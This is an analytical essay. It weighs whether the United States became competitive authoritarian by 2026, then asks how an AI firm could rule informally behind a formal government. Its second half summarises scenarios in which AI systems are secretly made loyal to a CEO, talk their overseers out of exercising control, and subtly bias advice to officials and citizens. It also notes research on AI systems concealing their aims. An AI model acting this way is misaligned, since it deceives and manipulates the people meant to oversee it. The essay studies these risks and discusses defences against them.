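They start with law enforcement. The administration removed career officials from the Justice Department and the FBI and put loyalists in charge, including some of Trump's personal lawyers. These agencies then investigated, or threatened to investigate, dozens of his opponents, including Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, and James Comey, a former director of the FBI. Most of the charges were petty. James and several others were accused of mortgage fraud, and investigators who look hard enough can find a mistake on almost anyone's mortgage form. Trump also pardoned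 nearly everyone who had taken part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, including people convicted of assaulting police officers.

The administration also targeted the opposition's funding and lawyers. Trump ordered an investigation of ActBlue, the platform Democrats use to raise funds. Reid Hoffman, one of the party's largest donors, cut back his giving and said he feared retribution. The government threatened law firms with ties to Democrats. Large top-tier firms represented the plaintiffs in about 75 percent of the lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in his first term, but in 15 percent in 2025.

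The law-firm figures are a rare measure of fear, but an imperfect one, because the share could also have fallen if smaller firms and campaign groups filed many more suits. Fear probably still explains much of the drop, which was large and came after the government had threatened specific firms.

Under Levitsky and Way's rule, abuse that tilts the playing field is enough to make a regime competitive authoritarian, so Levitsky and colleagues could reach their verdict without showing that anyone had rigged an American election.

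Levitsky and colleagues also think the change is reversible. American judges are more independent than those in any other competitive authoritarian regime, the army is professional, state governors have real power, and the opposition is united in one well-funded party. Trump is also less popular than Hugo Chávez, Fujimori and Putin were when they imposed authoritarian rule. Their approval ratings were all above 80 percent, while his was in the low 40s. Levitsky and colleagues expect the country to swing between flawed democracy and unstable competitive authoritarianism for years, as Ukraine did in the 1990s and early 2000s.

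### V-Dem's label and its founder's

V-Dem, the expert-rating project, reached a milder conclusion. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) downgraded the United States from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy". The country had held the higher rating for more than 50 years.

V-Dem sorts countries into four types, which Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* describes. Roughly, they are:

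- closed autocracies, where citizens cannot choose their rulers in multiparty elections;
- electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair enough to be democratic;
- electoral democracies, whose elections are free and fair in practice and which score above 0.5 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index;
- liberal democracies, which also have strong checks from courts and the legislature, civil liberties and the rule of law.

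The United States' score on the electoral index fell from 0.84 in 2024 to 0.74 in 2025. V-Dem puts the likely range for 2025 at 0.69 to 0.79, all of it well above 0.5. The country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index, which also covers checks on the executive, fell from 0.75 to 0.57. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 reflect a larger one-year drop.

Yet in February 2026 Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, said that the United States had already become an "electoral autocracy", according to Michigan Public's *Concerns over autocracy in the U.S. continue to grow* (2026). The V-Dem report he edited and co-wrote a month later still classified it as a democracy. V-Dem's scores describe the situation on 31 December 2025, so he may have been reacting to something more recent or using the term loosely. But his remark doesn't follow from V-Dem's published rule. For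 the United States to become an electoral autocracy on the index alone, its score would have had to fall another 0.24 points, more than twice its fall in all of 2025.

The report's summary calls the electoral side of American democracy "stable – for now". It looks stable partly because V-Dem's experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 scores reuse their ratings of the 2024 vote, which took place under President Joe Biden. V-Dem's steering committee notes that this limits how far the electoral index could fall. The 2025 scores are therefore weak evidence of how Trump's government would treat a national election.

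Other organisations recorded a much smaller decline. The table uses figures from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Drop, as a share of the scale | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index (0–1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% | Electoral democracy |
| Freedom House (0–100) | 84 | 81 | 3% | Free |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0–10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% | Flawed democracy |

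The three measures agree on the direction of change but differ on its size. Their scales aren't really comparable, because each combines different things. V-Dem's liberal index gives a lot of weight to checks on the executive, which is where its experts saw the worst damage. They lowered their rating of the legislature's constraints on the president by a third. The Economist Intelligence Unit also counts political participation and political culture, which need not decline when a president ignores Congress.

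The Polity project at the Center for Systemic Peace gave the harshest label, writing that the United States "is no longer considered a democracy". But Pew Research Center dates that statement to January 2025, the month Trump returned to office, so it can't be based on most of the events that Levitsky and colleagues describe.

### The critics' case

American Affairs' *Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?* answers an article in which Levitsky and Way predicted that American democracy would break down. It accepts their framework but says they misapplied it, because almost every adult can vote, the 2024 election showed very little sign of malpractice, no general or cleric limits what elected officials can do, and judges regularly rule against the president.

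The essay also examines whether the parties compete on a level playing field. In 2024 the governing party outspent its challenger and still lost. American media are diverse, and most newspapers and television channels report aggressively on the administration. Opposition politicians campaign freely and govern many of the states. In the competitive authoritarian regimes that Levitsky and Way first studied, such as Milošević's Serbia and Fujimori's Peru, the government had subdued parliament, most of the courts and much of the press. The essay accuses Levitsky and Way of "conceptual stretching", or widening a term until it covers cases it was never meant for.

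The essay also says of Levitsky and Way's own forecast, "This is, in fact, democracy." They had written that even in the worst case, judges, state governments and the army would constrain Trump, and that "There will be elections in 2028, and Republicans could lose them."

That reply is less decisive than it sounds. The essay says that an unfair playing field under competitive authoritarianism "prevents the opposition from conceivably winning power" unless the government makes a major mistake or a crisis occurs. But Levitsky and Way use uncertainty about the result to distinguish competitive from hegemonic authoritarianism, so it can't also distinguish competitive authoritarianism from democracy. They separate those two by whether the competition is fair.

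Some of the dispute is also about timing. An essay in American Affairs was finished in June 2025, before several of the prosecutions and most of the fight over electoral districts. Its evidence about elections came from 2024, so it has the same weakness as V-Dem's.

In early 2025 Elon Musk led DOGE, an effort to cut and reorganise federal agencies. The essay also argues that authoritarian rulers seldom destroy their own bureaucracies, because they want to use them. A ruler who wanted to indoctrinate children, for example, would be unlikely to try to abolish the Department of Education. This is a reasonable point about the agencies that Trump cut, but it doesn't apply to the Justice Department or the immigration police, which he kept and strengthened and which worry Levitsky and colleagues most.

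The essay suggests looking for state capture, in which powerful private interests reshape laws and agencies for their own benefit, rather than a new type of regime. State capture can happen in a working democracy. Musk's companies held large government contracts while he was influencing the agencies that regulated them. But the essay finds no conclusive evidence of systematic capture, since his role was public, opponents fought it in court, and he left after about five months. State capture is the term in this debate that comes closest to informal rule, because it describes an outsider making the state serve his own ends.

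Other critics make different objections. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, told NPR that the administration has legitimate complaints about liberal bias in universities and newsrooms, but that this doesn't justify all of its methods. The political scientist Kurt Weyland agrees that Trump was like a "steamroller" at first, but thinks opponents have since contained him. For example, the television host Jimmy Kimmel went off the air after a threat from the head of the broadcasting regulator, but soon returned and kept mocking Trump.

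Kaufman takes a middle position in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*. He thinks American democracy has deteriorated badly, but he reserves "competitive authoritarian" for countries that no longer meet a minimum standard of broad suffrage and elections that give the opposition a reasonable chance of replacing the government. He also cites a finding that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in the mid-1970s, at about $36,000 a person in today's money. The United States is at nearly $90,000, while Hungary, the richest backsliding country to have become authoritarian, was at about $26,000.

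This was a good reason to expect American democracy to survive, but it is weak evidence that it has, because if Levitsky and colleagues are right, the United States is the first exception.

### Losses in court, and whether the government obeyed

The government has lost some important cases. In February 2026 the Supreme Court, despite its six-to-three conservative majority, struck down the sweeping tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. Tariffs were central to his economic policy.

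He did not defy the ruling, but he quickly announced a new worldwide tariff under a different law, which allows at most 15 percent, for 150 days, unless Congress agrees to more. The court had constrained him, because he could no longer set any rate for as long as he liked, but it had constrained him less than it seemed to on the day of the judgment.

Trump's government has also lost political cases, which are a better test of whether he controls the courts. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charges against Comey and James because the prosecutor who brought them did not hold her post lawfully. Two grand juries then refused to charge James again. A court under the president's control would not have dismissed the charges. Levitsky and colleagues would answer that the investigations harm their targets even without a conviction, since the targets still have to pay lawyers and may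 lose their jobs or reputations.

The Supreme Court has often helped the administration too. According to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), the Court paused many lower-court orders, which let the government cut research grants and deport people to countries they did not come from. In June 2025 it ruled that lower courts could no longer block a policy nationwide in the usual way. A tally of rulings against the government exaggerates how much courts constrain it, because the tally includes orders that never took effect. It also leaves out lawsuits that people never brought because they couldn't find a lawyer.

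It is harder to judge whether the government obeyed a court than whether it lost the case, and some of the best-known disputes are not clearly obedience or defiance. In March 2025 a judge ordered the government to turn round planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador. The planes flew on, and officials argued that the order did not cover flights that had already left American airspace. The Supreme Court later lifted the judge's order, ruling that the migrants had sued in the wrong place.

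That same month, officials sent Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden it. In April the Supreme Court told the government to facilitate his release. For weeks officials said they could not make another country give him up. In June they brought him back to face criminal charges.

The government eventually obeyed, but slowly and on its own terms. Classifying the case as either compliance or defiance would leave out either the man's two months in prison or his return home. Researchers would learn more by recording how long the government took to obey each order, how much of the order it carried out, and what it gave up by obeying. The government also gave up little by returning one man, so even prompt compliance would not have shown how it would treat an order that threatened its hold on power.

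### The midterm elections of 3 November 2026

The midterms gave both sides better evidence to argue about. Before the vote, Levitsky and colleagues thought some manipulation was likely and warned that "even relatively modest manipulation could be decisive". The administration was suing states for voter data. Republican states had redrawn their congressional districts mid-decade to gain seats, and Trump's allies had openly encouraged them.

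The Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections. By 4 December Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats, at least 87 more than the Republicans, with two races undecided. Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, reports that no party had won as many since 1990. Republicans had held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) estimated that Democrats would have at least 54, and they later won Mississippi too. They even took seats in Texas and South Carolina, according to Skinner (2026), in *Colom vs. Hyde-Smith*.

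Redrawing the districts seems to have helped the Republicans little. CBS News reported that Democrats avoided major losses from it and won more than 40 districts that Republicans had held. A party that redraws a map to win more seats usually has to spread its voters more thinly. For example, a party with 65 percent support in one district and 45 percent in the next could redraw them to have 55 percent in each and win both in a normal year. But if it then lost six points everywhere, it would lose both, while under the old map it would have kept one. Fidesz's seat bonus failed in much the same way.

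Some of the losers accepted the result, and others did not. Mississippi had not elected a Democratic senator since 1982, and Republicans run its elections. Scott Colom, the Democrat, led Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith by only 4,585 votes when the race was called (Kupfer and Note, 2026, *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi Senate race as Hyde-Smith concedes*). She still conceded. In Minnesota, a recount lasting several days settled a close House race.

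Trump was less gracious. A week before the vote he said he would respect the results "if they're honest elections", and on election night he seemed to accept them. *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results* (Schneid, 2026) reports that on 9 November he asked online, "Does anybody really believe that this 'Election' was honest", and blamed voting machines. *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that he offered no evidence. Some in his party were already tired of election denial. The day after the election, a Republican county official in Arizona warned his colleagues that it had to stop, as News From The States reported in *Election denialism losing steam* (2026).

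By early December, Trump's complaints had not changed who would sit in the new Congress, which was due to take office in January. The Democrats had chosen Hakeem Jeffries to be the next Speaker of the House.

This rules out the idea that American elections are a façade. It also counts against the fear that modest manipulation would decide the midterms, although a closer race would have been a harder test. But it doesn't refute Levitsky and colleagues' main claim, because oppositions can win under competitive authoritarianism, as Hungary's did in April. A midterm election also couldn't remove the president, whose use of the Justice Department is central to their case.

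### Which facts would move both sides?

The new Congress should provide some of the best evidence. In 2025 the Republican majority let Trump take over decisions on spending and tariffs. V-Dem's experts treated this as a collapse of legislative constraints, but a defender could say that Congress agreed with him. The majority that takes over in January won't. If officials answer its subpoenas and spend money as it directs, the critics will have a stronger case that the constraints were there all along. If officials refuse without consequence, Levitsky and colleagues will have the stronger case.

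V-Dem's ratings may be misleading. Its score for the legislature could rise sharply just because the other party won an election, even if Trump behaves as before.

Researchers could also compare how often prosecutors pursue Trump's critics with how often they pursue other people whose mortgage forms contain the same kind of mistake. Similar rates would make it hard to keep calling these cases persecution. If prosecutors pursued almost nobody except critics, Turley's point about legitimate complaints would not explain the difference. If large law firms and donors returned to the opposition after the midterms, that would suggest that opposing the government had become less risky.

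The 2028 presidential election matters most because it decides who controls the executive. Both sides would have to take the outcome into account if a defeated government refused to leave office, or if it left after a fair campaign in which its critics had nothing to fear.

No fact can settle how fair a contest must be before a country counts as a democracy, so people who agree on the facts can still classify a country differently. Suppose everyone agreed that the government investigates its critics with little justification, that some donors have stopped giving, and that the opposition can still win. Levitsky and colleagues would call that competitive authoritarianism, because the government is abusing state power to gain an unfair advantage. Kaufman would call it a damaged democracy, because the opposition has a reasonable chance of winning. V-Dem would probably call it an electoral democracy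 if its experts judged the voting free and fair.

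## What would rule by an AI firm behind a formal government look like?

The dispute about the United States is over how far a president has used the state against his opponents. A company that got its way with every president would not need to prosecute anyone. It would still get the decisions it cared about even if elections were fair, judges ruled against ministers and the government changed hands.

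Nobody has documented an AI firm ruling a country from behind a formal government, so the most detailed accounts are fictional scenarios. Writing a scenario requires specifying who does what and in what order, which makes the weak steps easier to find, though it can't show that the outcome is likely.

### A chief executive as shogun

Alex Kastner (2025) wrote the more dramatic of two such scenarios, the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group, and Kastner borrows the very fast timetable of its earlier scenario, AI 2027. He makes four assumptions:

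1. Developers can give AI systems the goals they intend.
2. Checking what goals a system has is harder, or companies neglect to do it, so nobody catches the plot.
3. One company in one country has a commanding lead.
4. The head of that company wants power and takes it when he gets the chance.

Kastner admits some tension in this list. If nobody can tell what goals a system has, it is hard to see how its developers could be sure of giving it the right ones. He says many people at frontier companies believe both things, but that safety researchers are more pessimistic about whether developers can give a system the right goals, an assumption that "might very well be false".

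In the scenario, the chief executive of the fictional company OpenBrain expects the government to take control of it. In August 2027, before that happens, he secretly makes the company's AI systems loyal to him. Later that year, the president sets up an oversight committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access and puts company decisions to a vote. On paper, this gives the government control, but the committee's members take advice from the AI they are supposed to oversee, and it talks the ambitious ones out of seeking more control.

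The chief executive then removes his competitors. The committee persuades the president to combine all American computing power in one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. Rival chief executives are suspicious and demand that their own AI systems examine his. The government agrees, but these weaker systems find nothing, and the rivals' continued complaints look like envy. OpenBrain's AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and social media, where it quietly promotes stories that flatter the chief executive. One of his allies wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him special adviser, and he gradually replaces the president's other advisers with loyalists.

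By then he could probably seize power openly, but he has no reason to. He becomes "a shogun-like figure", and the president keeps legal authority but has no real power. When China wants to divide the world into spheres of influence, its diplomats negotiate with him first, and the two heads of state then meet for a ceremony.

The comparison with Japan also shows how much depends on the company's lead over its rivals. The emperor's authority mattered again in 1867–68 because two domains outside the shogun's control had armies. Kastner's chief executive has already absorbed his rivals and put his systems into the military, so the president can turn to nobody of comparable strength. If one other company had kept up, the president's signature might still have mattered.

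Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI systems do not take over by themselves. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance of an AI takeover would have to halve those figures, to between 1 and 10 percent. The range includes open dictatorship, so the group's estimates for a hidden one would presumably be lower. It leaves out takeovers by several people acting together, which would make the total higher. These estimates are guesses, and they differ by a factor of ten among colleagues at one small organisation.

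### An oversight council with one supplier

Rose Hadshar (2025) tells a slower story in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2029 a fictional American company, Apex AI, builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The American government fears losing to China, so it puts all the country's AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

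By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. Apex wants to merge with Paradox AI, which would give them 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes blocking the merger, but the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that blocking it would let China overtake the United States and cause an economic collapse, and the proposal "dies quietly." Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear persuasive arguments that it is in the national interest, but most of those advisers are also made by Apex or Paradox.

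Hadshar calls the scenario "very stylised" and doesn't give it a probability. The scenario requires AI that can speed up its own development and replace a large share of workers, a government that centralises AI development, and a bias in Apex's systems too subtle for weaker AI to detect. It doesn't require one company to start with a long lead or anyone to seize power.

Apex formally holds three of the council's nine seats, so the other members could defeat it six to three in any vote. Its de facto power comes from writing most of the proposals and evaluating the options that all nine members see, which an outsider who only counted seats would miss. The merger would be just as hard to interpret from outside. If a president drops a plan after reading a gloomy forecast, he may have been manipulated or may have listened to good advice, and in neither case does anyone vote against him or defy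 an order.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi published by 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a version in which ordinary politics survives almost intact. She doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote, but she describes parties increasingly choosing their candidates with AI that is biased towards people who approve of what the big technology companies are doing. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete over who will hand out the most money, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, "a small group of oligarchs" decides foreign policy and what to invest in. The elections would still decide who holds office, unlike the façade elections in Egypt and Uzbekistan, but the offices would be closer to a façade, at least on the questions the oligarchs cared about.

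In both full scenarios, fear of falling behind China leads the government to centralise AI development. In Kastner's scenario, this shuts down the rival projects that might have kept OpenBrain in check. In Hadshar's, the companies stay separate but come under a council that depends on one of them for its information. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) advises governments not to centralise AI development unless they need to for other reasons, such as keeping dangerous technology from terrorists.

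The agreement between these works is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are closer to one line of thought than to three independent ones. Hadshar co-wrote Forethought's report with two others, and Kastner says he drew heavily on it.

### Why might the usual checks fail?

A company could be very powerful without ruling anyone. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set a high standard for the worst case. AI must let one actor or a small group acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower most people, and the result must be entrenched, "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Plahotniuc's rule in Moldova would not meet the last condition, since it collapsed within a week once his opponents joined forces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't show that people have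 lost power permanently, and that anyone who claims it will lead to permanent loss must explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

There are at least four explanations, and each could operate without the others.

**Advice.** Politicians may come to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is", according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). A company's AI could favour the company because someone trained it to, or because nobody thought carefully about how training might skew it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that if AI selects what citizens see before officials know that a story is spreading, the state's authority depends on whoever controls the AI.

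Qureshi asked why people wouldn't simply distrust what an AI said about powerful people. Hadshar replied that people believe plenty of what they read on the internet, and that events may move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. She worries more about bias mild enough to tolerate, because people would stop using systems that were blatantly biased. She is also more concerned about how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in ten or twenty years than about the general public. A company whose systems advised ministers, judges and reporters could influence them without buying them, whereas Montesinos had to buy Peru's television channels one at a time and missed one.

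**Revenue and administration.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. States that get most of their revenue from oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government might neglect voters for the same reason.

This comparison supports only half of the conclusion. A ruler with oil usually controls the oil, so he doesn't depend on anyone else for the money. Money from a company makes a government less dependent on voters, but it gives the company power over the government only if the company can withhold it. A company that couldn't move its data centres abroad might be easy to tax. A company gains power more directly when the government depends on it for administration. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*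 (2026) warns that states which depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing may become less able to run essential services and enforce their own rules. A tax office that can't operate without a company's software will find it hard to audit that company.

**Personnel.** Kastner's chief executive fills the president's staff with his own people, as Ivanishvili's critics say he did in Georgia. This is the least new of the four and probably the easiest to notice, because newspapers report who gets appointed. It might also become less necessary as AI systems replace officials, because the firm would no longer need those officials to be loyal.

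Every ruler so far, Orbán included, has needed other people to carry out his orders. Forethought expects sufficiently advanced AI to remove this limit, because a leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey only him. The same applies inside companies. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and a project that needs only a handful of people has far fewer who might refuse or talk to a reporter.

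Hidden loyalties could strengthen all four. In 2025, Forethought noted that researchers had already trained AI systems to conceal their aims, but that the deception was basic and easy to detect. More capable systems might conceal their aims better, although detection methods should improve too.

Kulveit and colleagues don't think anyone has to plot. Each company and ministry could adopt AI because it works better than people, and the public would lose influence as a side effect. This makes their argument harder to dismiss than Kastner's, since it doesn't require an unusually malicious chief executive. But it also supports a conclusion other than rule by a firm, because executives may lose control to their own AI systems if people become unnecessary everywhere.

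### When would a firm stop obeying?

Under the earlier condition, C < p × q × L, a dominant actor obeys when it would lose less by obeying than it expects to lose through punishment for defiance. The ruler who faced C = 10, p = 0.9, q = 0.4 and L = 100 expected to lose 36 by defying and only 10 by obeying, so he obeyed.

Suppose a court or regulator orders an AI firm to do something that would cost it 10, but now p = 0.3, q = 0.4 and L = 40. The expected loss from defiance is 0.3 × 0.4 × 40 = 4.8, which is less than 10, so the firm disobeys. No law has changed, and the court or regulator has all the powers it had before. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

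| Mechanism | Term it mainly lowers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control of advice | p, the chance that others notice | Officials learn about the firm through its own systems |
| Revenue and administration | L, what the firm loses if they act | A heavy penalty would hurt the government too, so it chooses a light one |
| Personnel | q, the chance that they act | The people who would have to act owe their jobs to the firm |
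| Less need for human cooperation | q | Strikes, resignations and refusals no longer stop anything |

Secrecy within companies would also lower p. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. Outsiders would then judge a company by weaker systems than the ones it uses itself.

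In this example, the firm disobeys only if both p and L fall. If only p falls, to 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12. If only L falls, to 40, it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 40 = 14.4. The firm obeys in both cases. A government could approve AI advisers for its regulators one year and move its tax system onto the same company's software the next. Each decision might look safe to the officials who reviewed it, because neither on its own would make the firm defy a court.

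The example holds q at 0.4, so the firm stops obeying even though officials are as willing to act as before. With the new values of p and L, q would have to rise above 0.83 before the firm obeyed again.

Some factors could have the opposite effect. A firm worth trillions of dollars has more to lose than a small one, which would raise L. But a court order to stop using a very valuable system would also cost the firm more, which would raise C.

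### How this differs from competitive authoritarianism

An incumbent in a competitive authoritarian regime has to keep winning elections, so he tilts the playing field against opposition parties. An AI firm doesn't stand for election. Its opponents are rival companies that could replace it, regulators who could restrain it, and voters who could elect a government willing to do either. It might therefore tilt the field without acting against opposition parties. In Kastner's scenario, the decisive abuse is the government's transfer of the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain, which happens before the election and doesn't interfere with the voting.

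Ministers might be very worried about an election that hardly concerned the firm, because whoever won would inherit the same advisers, tax system and supplier. Calling this competitive authoritarianism would be misleading, because the winners would no longer decide certain things.

The firm could also supply the information that people use to judge it. Orbán's loyalists controlled most of Hungary's media, but foreign observers, pollsters and V-Dem's experts had other sources. If all three came to rely on the same few AI systems to read the news and summarise the evidence, they could all make the same mistake. V-Dem's statistical model can't correct an error that all its experts share.

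### Would rivals, governments and voters stop it?

An AI firm would struggle to deceive a government that can get a second opinion. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Even in such a concentrated market, a ministry that distrusted one company's advice could ask two others. It could also download an open-weight model, which is available to anybody, and run it on its own computers, where the developer couldn't change it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that these models have been catching up. In a July 2026 test by the British and American governments, however, China's open-weight Kimi K3 broke into a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

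Kastner agrees that close competition would make his scenario much harder. But competition may not last. Hadshar's scenario starts with close competitors, which the government then brings under one council. If AI takes over AI research, the leading company might pull ahead too quickly for the others to catch up. Even while competition lasts, rivals won't disagree about everything. If a minister asked three companies' systems whether to tax AI companies more heavily, all three might advise against it. Competition is therefore a good reason to doubt that one firm could rule alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that the industry could.

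Governments also have courts, police and armies, and companies need the state to enforce their contracts and protect their property. The American government used some of this power in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it turned the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who say that no government had previously enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. With one letter under an existing law, the government had imposed a binding constraint that forced a leading company to withdraw its best products.

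It is less clear how long governments will be able to do this. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how they could lose the ability to restrain AI development, a question closely related to whether a firm could rule. He classes AI companies' political influence as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. He also warns that a point of no return may come without a clear sign beforehand. In June 2026, some businesses that used the models had to stop in the middle of their work. If hospitals and air defences had also depended on them, the government could still legally have sent the letter, but it would have had much more reason not to.

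Hadshar points out that closer government oversight of AI companies could prevent a company from seizing power but could also help an abusive government seize it. The companies are one of the checks on such a government, and a president who could shut down any AI company he disliked would have a powerful weapon against his opponents.

A third objection is that almost everyone would lose. Presidents, legislators, generals, newspaper owners, the heads of rival companies and voters all have power now, and they would fight to keep it. 80,000 Hours treats this as one of the main reasons that power might stay dispersed, and there is historical precedent for it. Moldova's pro-Russian Socialists and pro-European ACUM had little in common except wanting Plahotniuc gone, but that was enough for them to unite and force him from power.

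But they knew who their opponent was. People can resist a loss of power only if they notice it in time and agree on the cause. The rival chief executives in Kastner's story notice, but nobody believes them. Powerful people may also have reasons to go along with each step. A general wants better weapons than China's, a minister wants a cheaper tax office, and a voter wants a larger payment from the state. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions don't automatically correct one another. The state can regulate companies, but companies can use their wealth to influence the state, as tobacco firms did for decades.

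AI could help a company's overseers as well as the company. A small regulator could use it to read every contract and filing, which would raise p. Voters could use it to find others who agree with them and act together, which would raise q. Hadshar thinks good tools of this kind might make the majority more powerful than it has ever been. Kastner is also more hopeful than his story suggests. He thinks an appropriately concerned government should be able to stop executives from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI systems from developing harmful goals of their own. An ambitious executive would have to worry about those goals too, because he couldn't tell whether an AI was loyal to him or using him.

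The difficulty is where the overseers get their AI. If they buy it from the company they oversee, they are in the position of Hadshar's council. If they buy it from a competitor, it may be weaker than what the company uses internally. Forethought therefore recommends that companies share even capabilities too dangerous for public release with trusted outsiders, such as auditors and representatives of the legislature and the executive, while several parties monitor how those capabilities are used. It also recommends that several independent AI projects supply the military. Companies with similar capabilities could then monitor each other's systems. This would work only while several such companies existed and were willing to let outsiders use their best systems.

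## Which indicators would reveal informal rule by an AI firm, and what do they show now?

There is no accepted way to measure whether an AI company is ruling a country informally. V-Dem rates governments, and market shares show how concentrated an industry is, but neither shows whether a ministry could still refuse something a company badly wanted. Two projects that come closer are a proposed index of power over AI and a World Bank survey of firms that buy laws.

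### Two measures that come close

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, proposed the index in 2025. They start from Robert Dahl's idea that power is a relation between two actors, so a single score for a company's "total power" would mean little. For each pair, such as a company and a government, they would record:

- the resources the first actor has, such as money, data or computing power;
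- the means by which it uses them, such as lobbying or funding research;
- which of the second actor's decisions it can affect;
- how much it changes the probability of those decisions;
- what it costs the first actor to exert influence;
- what it costs the second actor to comply.

Suppose a government has a 20 percent chance of dropping a bill if a company stays silent and a 70 percent chance if the company lobbies against it. Lobbying then raises the probability by 50 percentage points. But nobody observes both probabilities, because the government either faces the lobbying or doesn't.

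The index has no scores yet. Kim and colleagues suggest that a panel from companies, universities, government and civil society should choose what to measure. The panellists would answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own, repeating this until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity should make it harder for well-known experts to dominate, which matters when some panellists work for the companies under study.

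The plan treats the technology sector as one of four broad groups, although the final index could divide it further. Without that division, the index might show that the sector was gaining power over governments but not whether any one firm was getting its way. The plan also focuses on power that one actor visibly exercises over another. Kim and colleagues cite critics of Dahl who argued that power includes keeping questions off the agenda and shaping what people want, and they say the index could expand to cover both. A firm that governed through its advice to ministers would rely mostly on these less visible kinds of power.

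In the summer of 1999, interviewers for a World Bank survey questioned managers at about 3,000 firms in 20 countries of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, including Moldova and Georgia. In *Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture*, Hellman, Jones and colleagues (2000) defined state capture as firms' efforts to shape laws, rules and decrees through private payments to officials, and found it prevalent in several of these countries.

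*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) distinguishes capture from influence, in which a firm shapes the rules without paying officials, and from everyday bribery over how officials apply the rules. It found that capture and influence were associated with specific benefits for the firm, while everyday bribery was not.

The survey asked managers about their own experience, which is better than asking outsiders for their impressions. Hellman and colleagues also checked whether pessimism led managers in some countries to exaggerate more than those in others, a concern critics later raised about V-Dem's experts. They compared managers' complaints about telephone service with the number of lines per person, and their complaints about exchange rates with how much those rates had moved. They found little sign of a difference between countries in how much managers exaggerated.

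But the survey covered only about 150 firms per country on average, and interviewers picked them at random from business directories to fill quotas for size and industry. A dominant company might not have been in the sample, and if it was, it would have counted the same as any other firm. The definition of capture also depends on payments, which an AI firm might never need to make if officials already relied on its advice or software. The definition of influence includes that case, but it also includes ordinary lobbying.

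### Six things to count

The six indicators below for AI companies are adapted from the tests that political scientists apply to rulers and from signs that were visible in Bengal, Moldova and Georgia. The adaptation doesn't come from any published index, and nobody has tested it.

| Indicator | What to count | Where the data lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unwelcome decisions | Decisions a firm opposed that officials adopted and enforced and the firm obeyed | Public comments, ballot results, permits, court records |
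| 2. Cost of opposition | Sackings, lawsuits, lost contracts and campaign attacks suffered by the firm's opponents, compared with similar people who kept quiet | Court and election filings, press reports, letters from staff |
| 3. Independent knowledge | Important facts that overseers learned without the firm's consent, and how long it took | Evaluators' reports, incident notices, subpoenas |
| 4. Authorship | Key passages of laws and official assessments that came from the firm or its AI, and whether they survived objections | Drafts, lobbying records, government contracts |
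| 5. Electoral defeats | Competitive races and ballot measures that the firm's side lost | Election filings, independent race ratings |
| 6. Prior settlement | Decisions in which the formal body only approved terms that officials had already agreed with the firm | Official diaries, emails, evidence from lawsuits |

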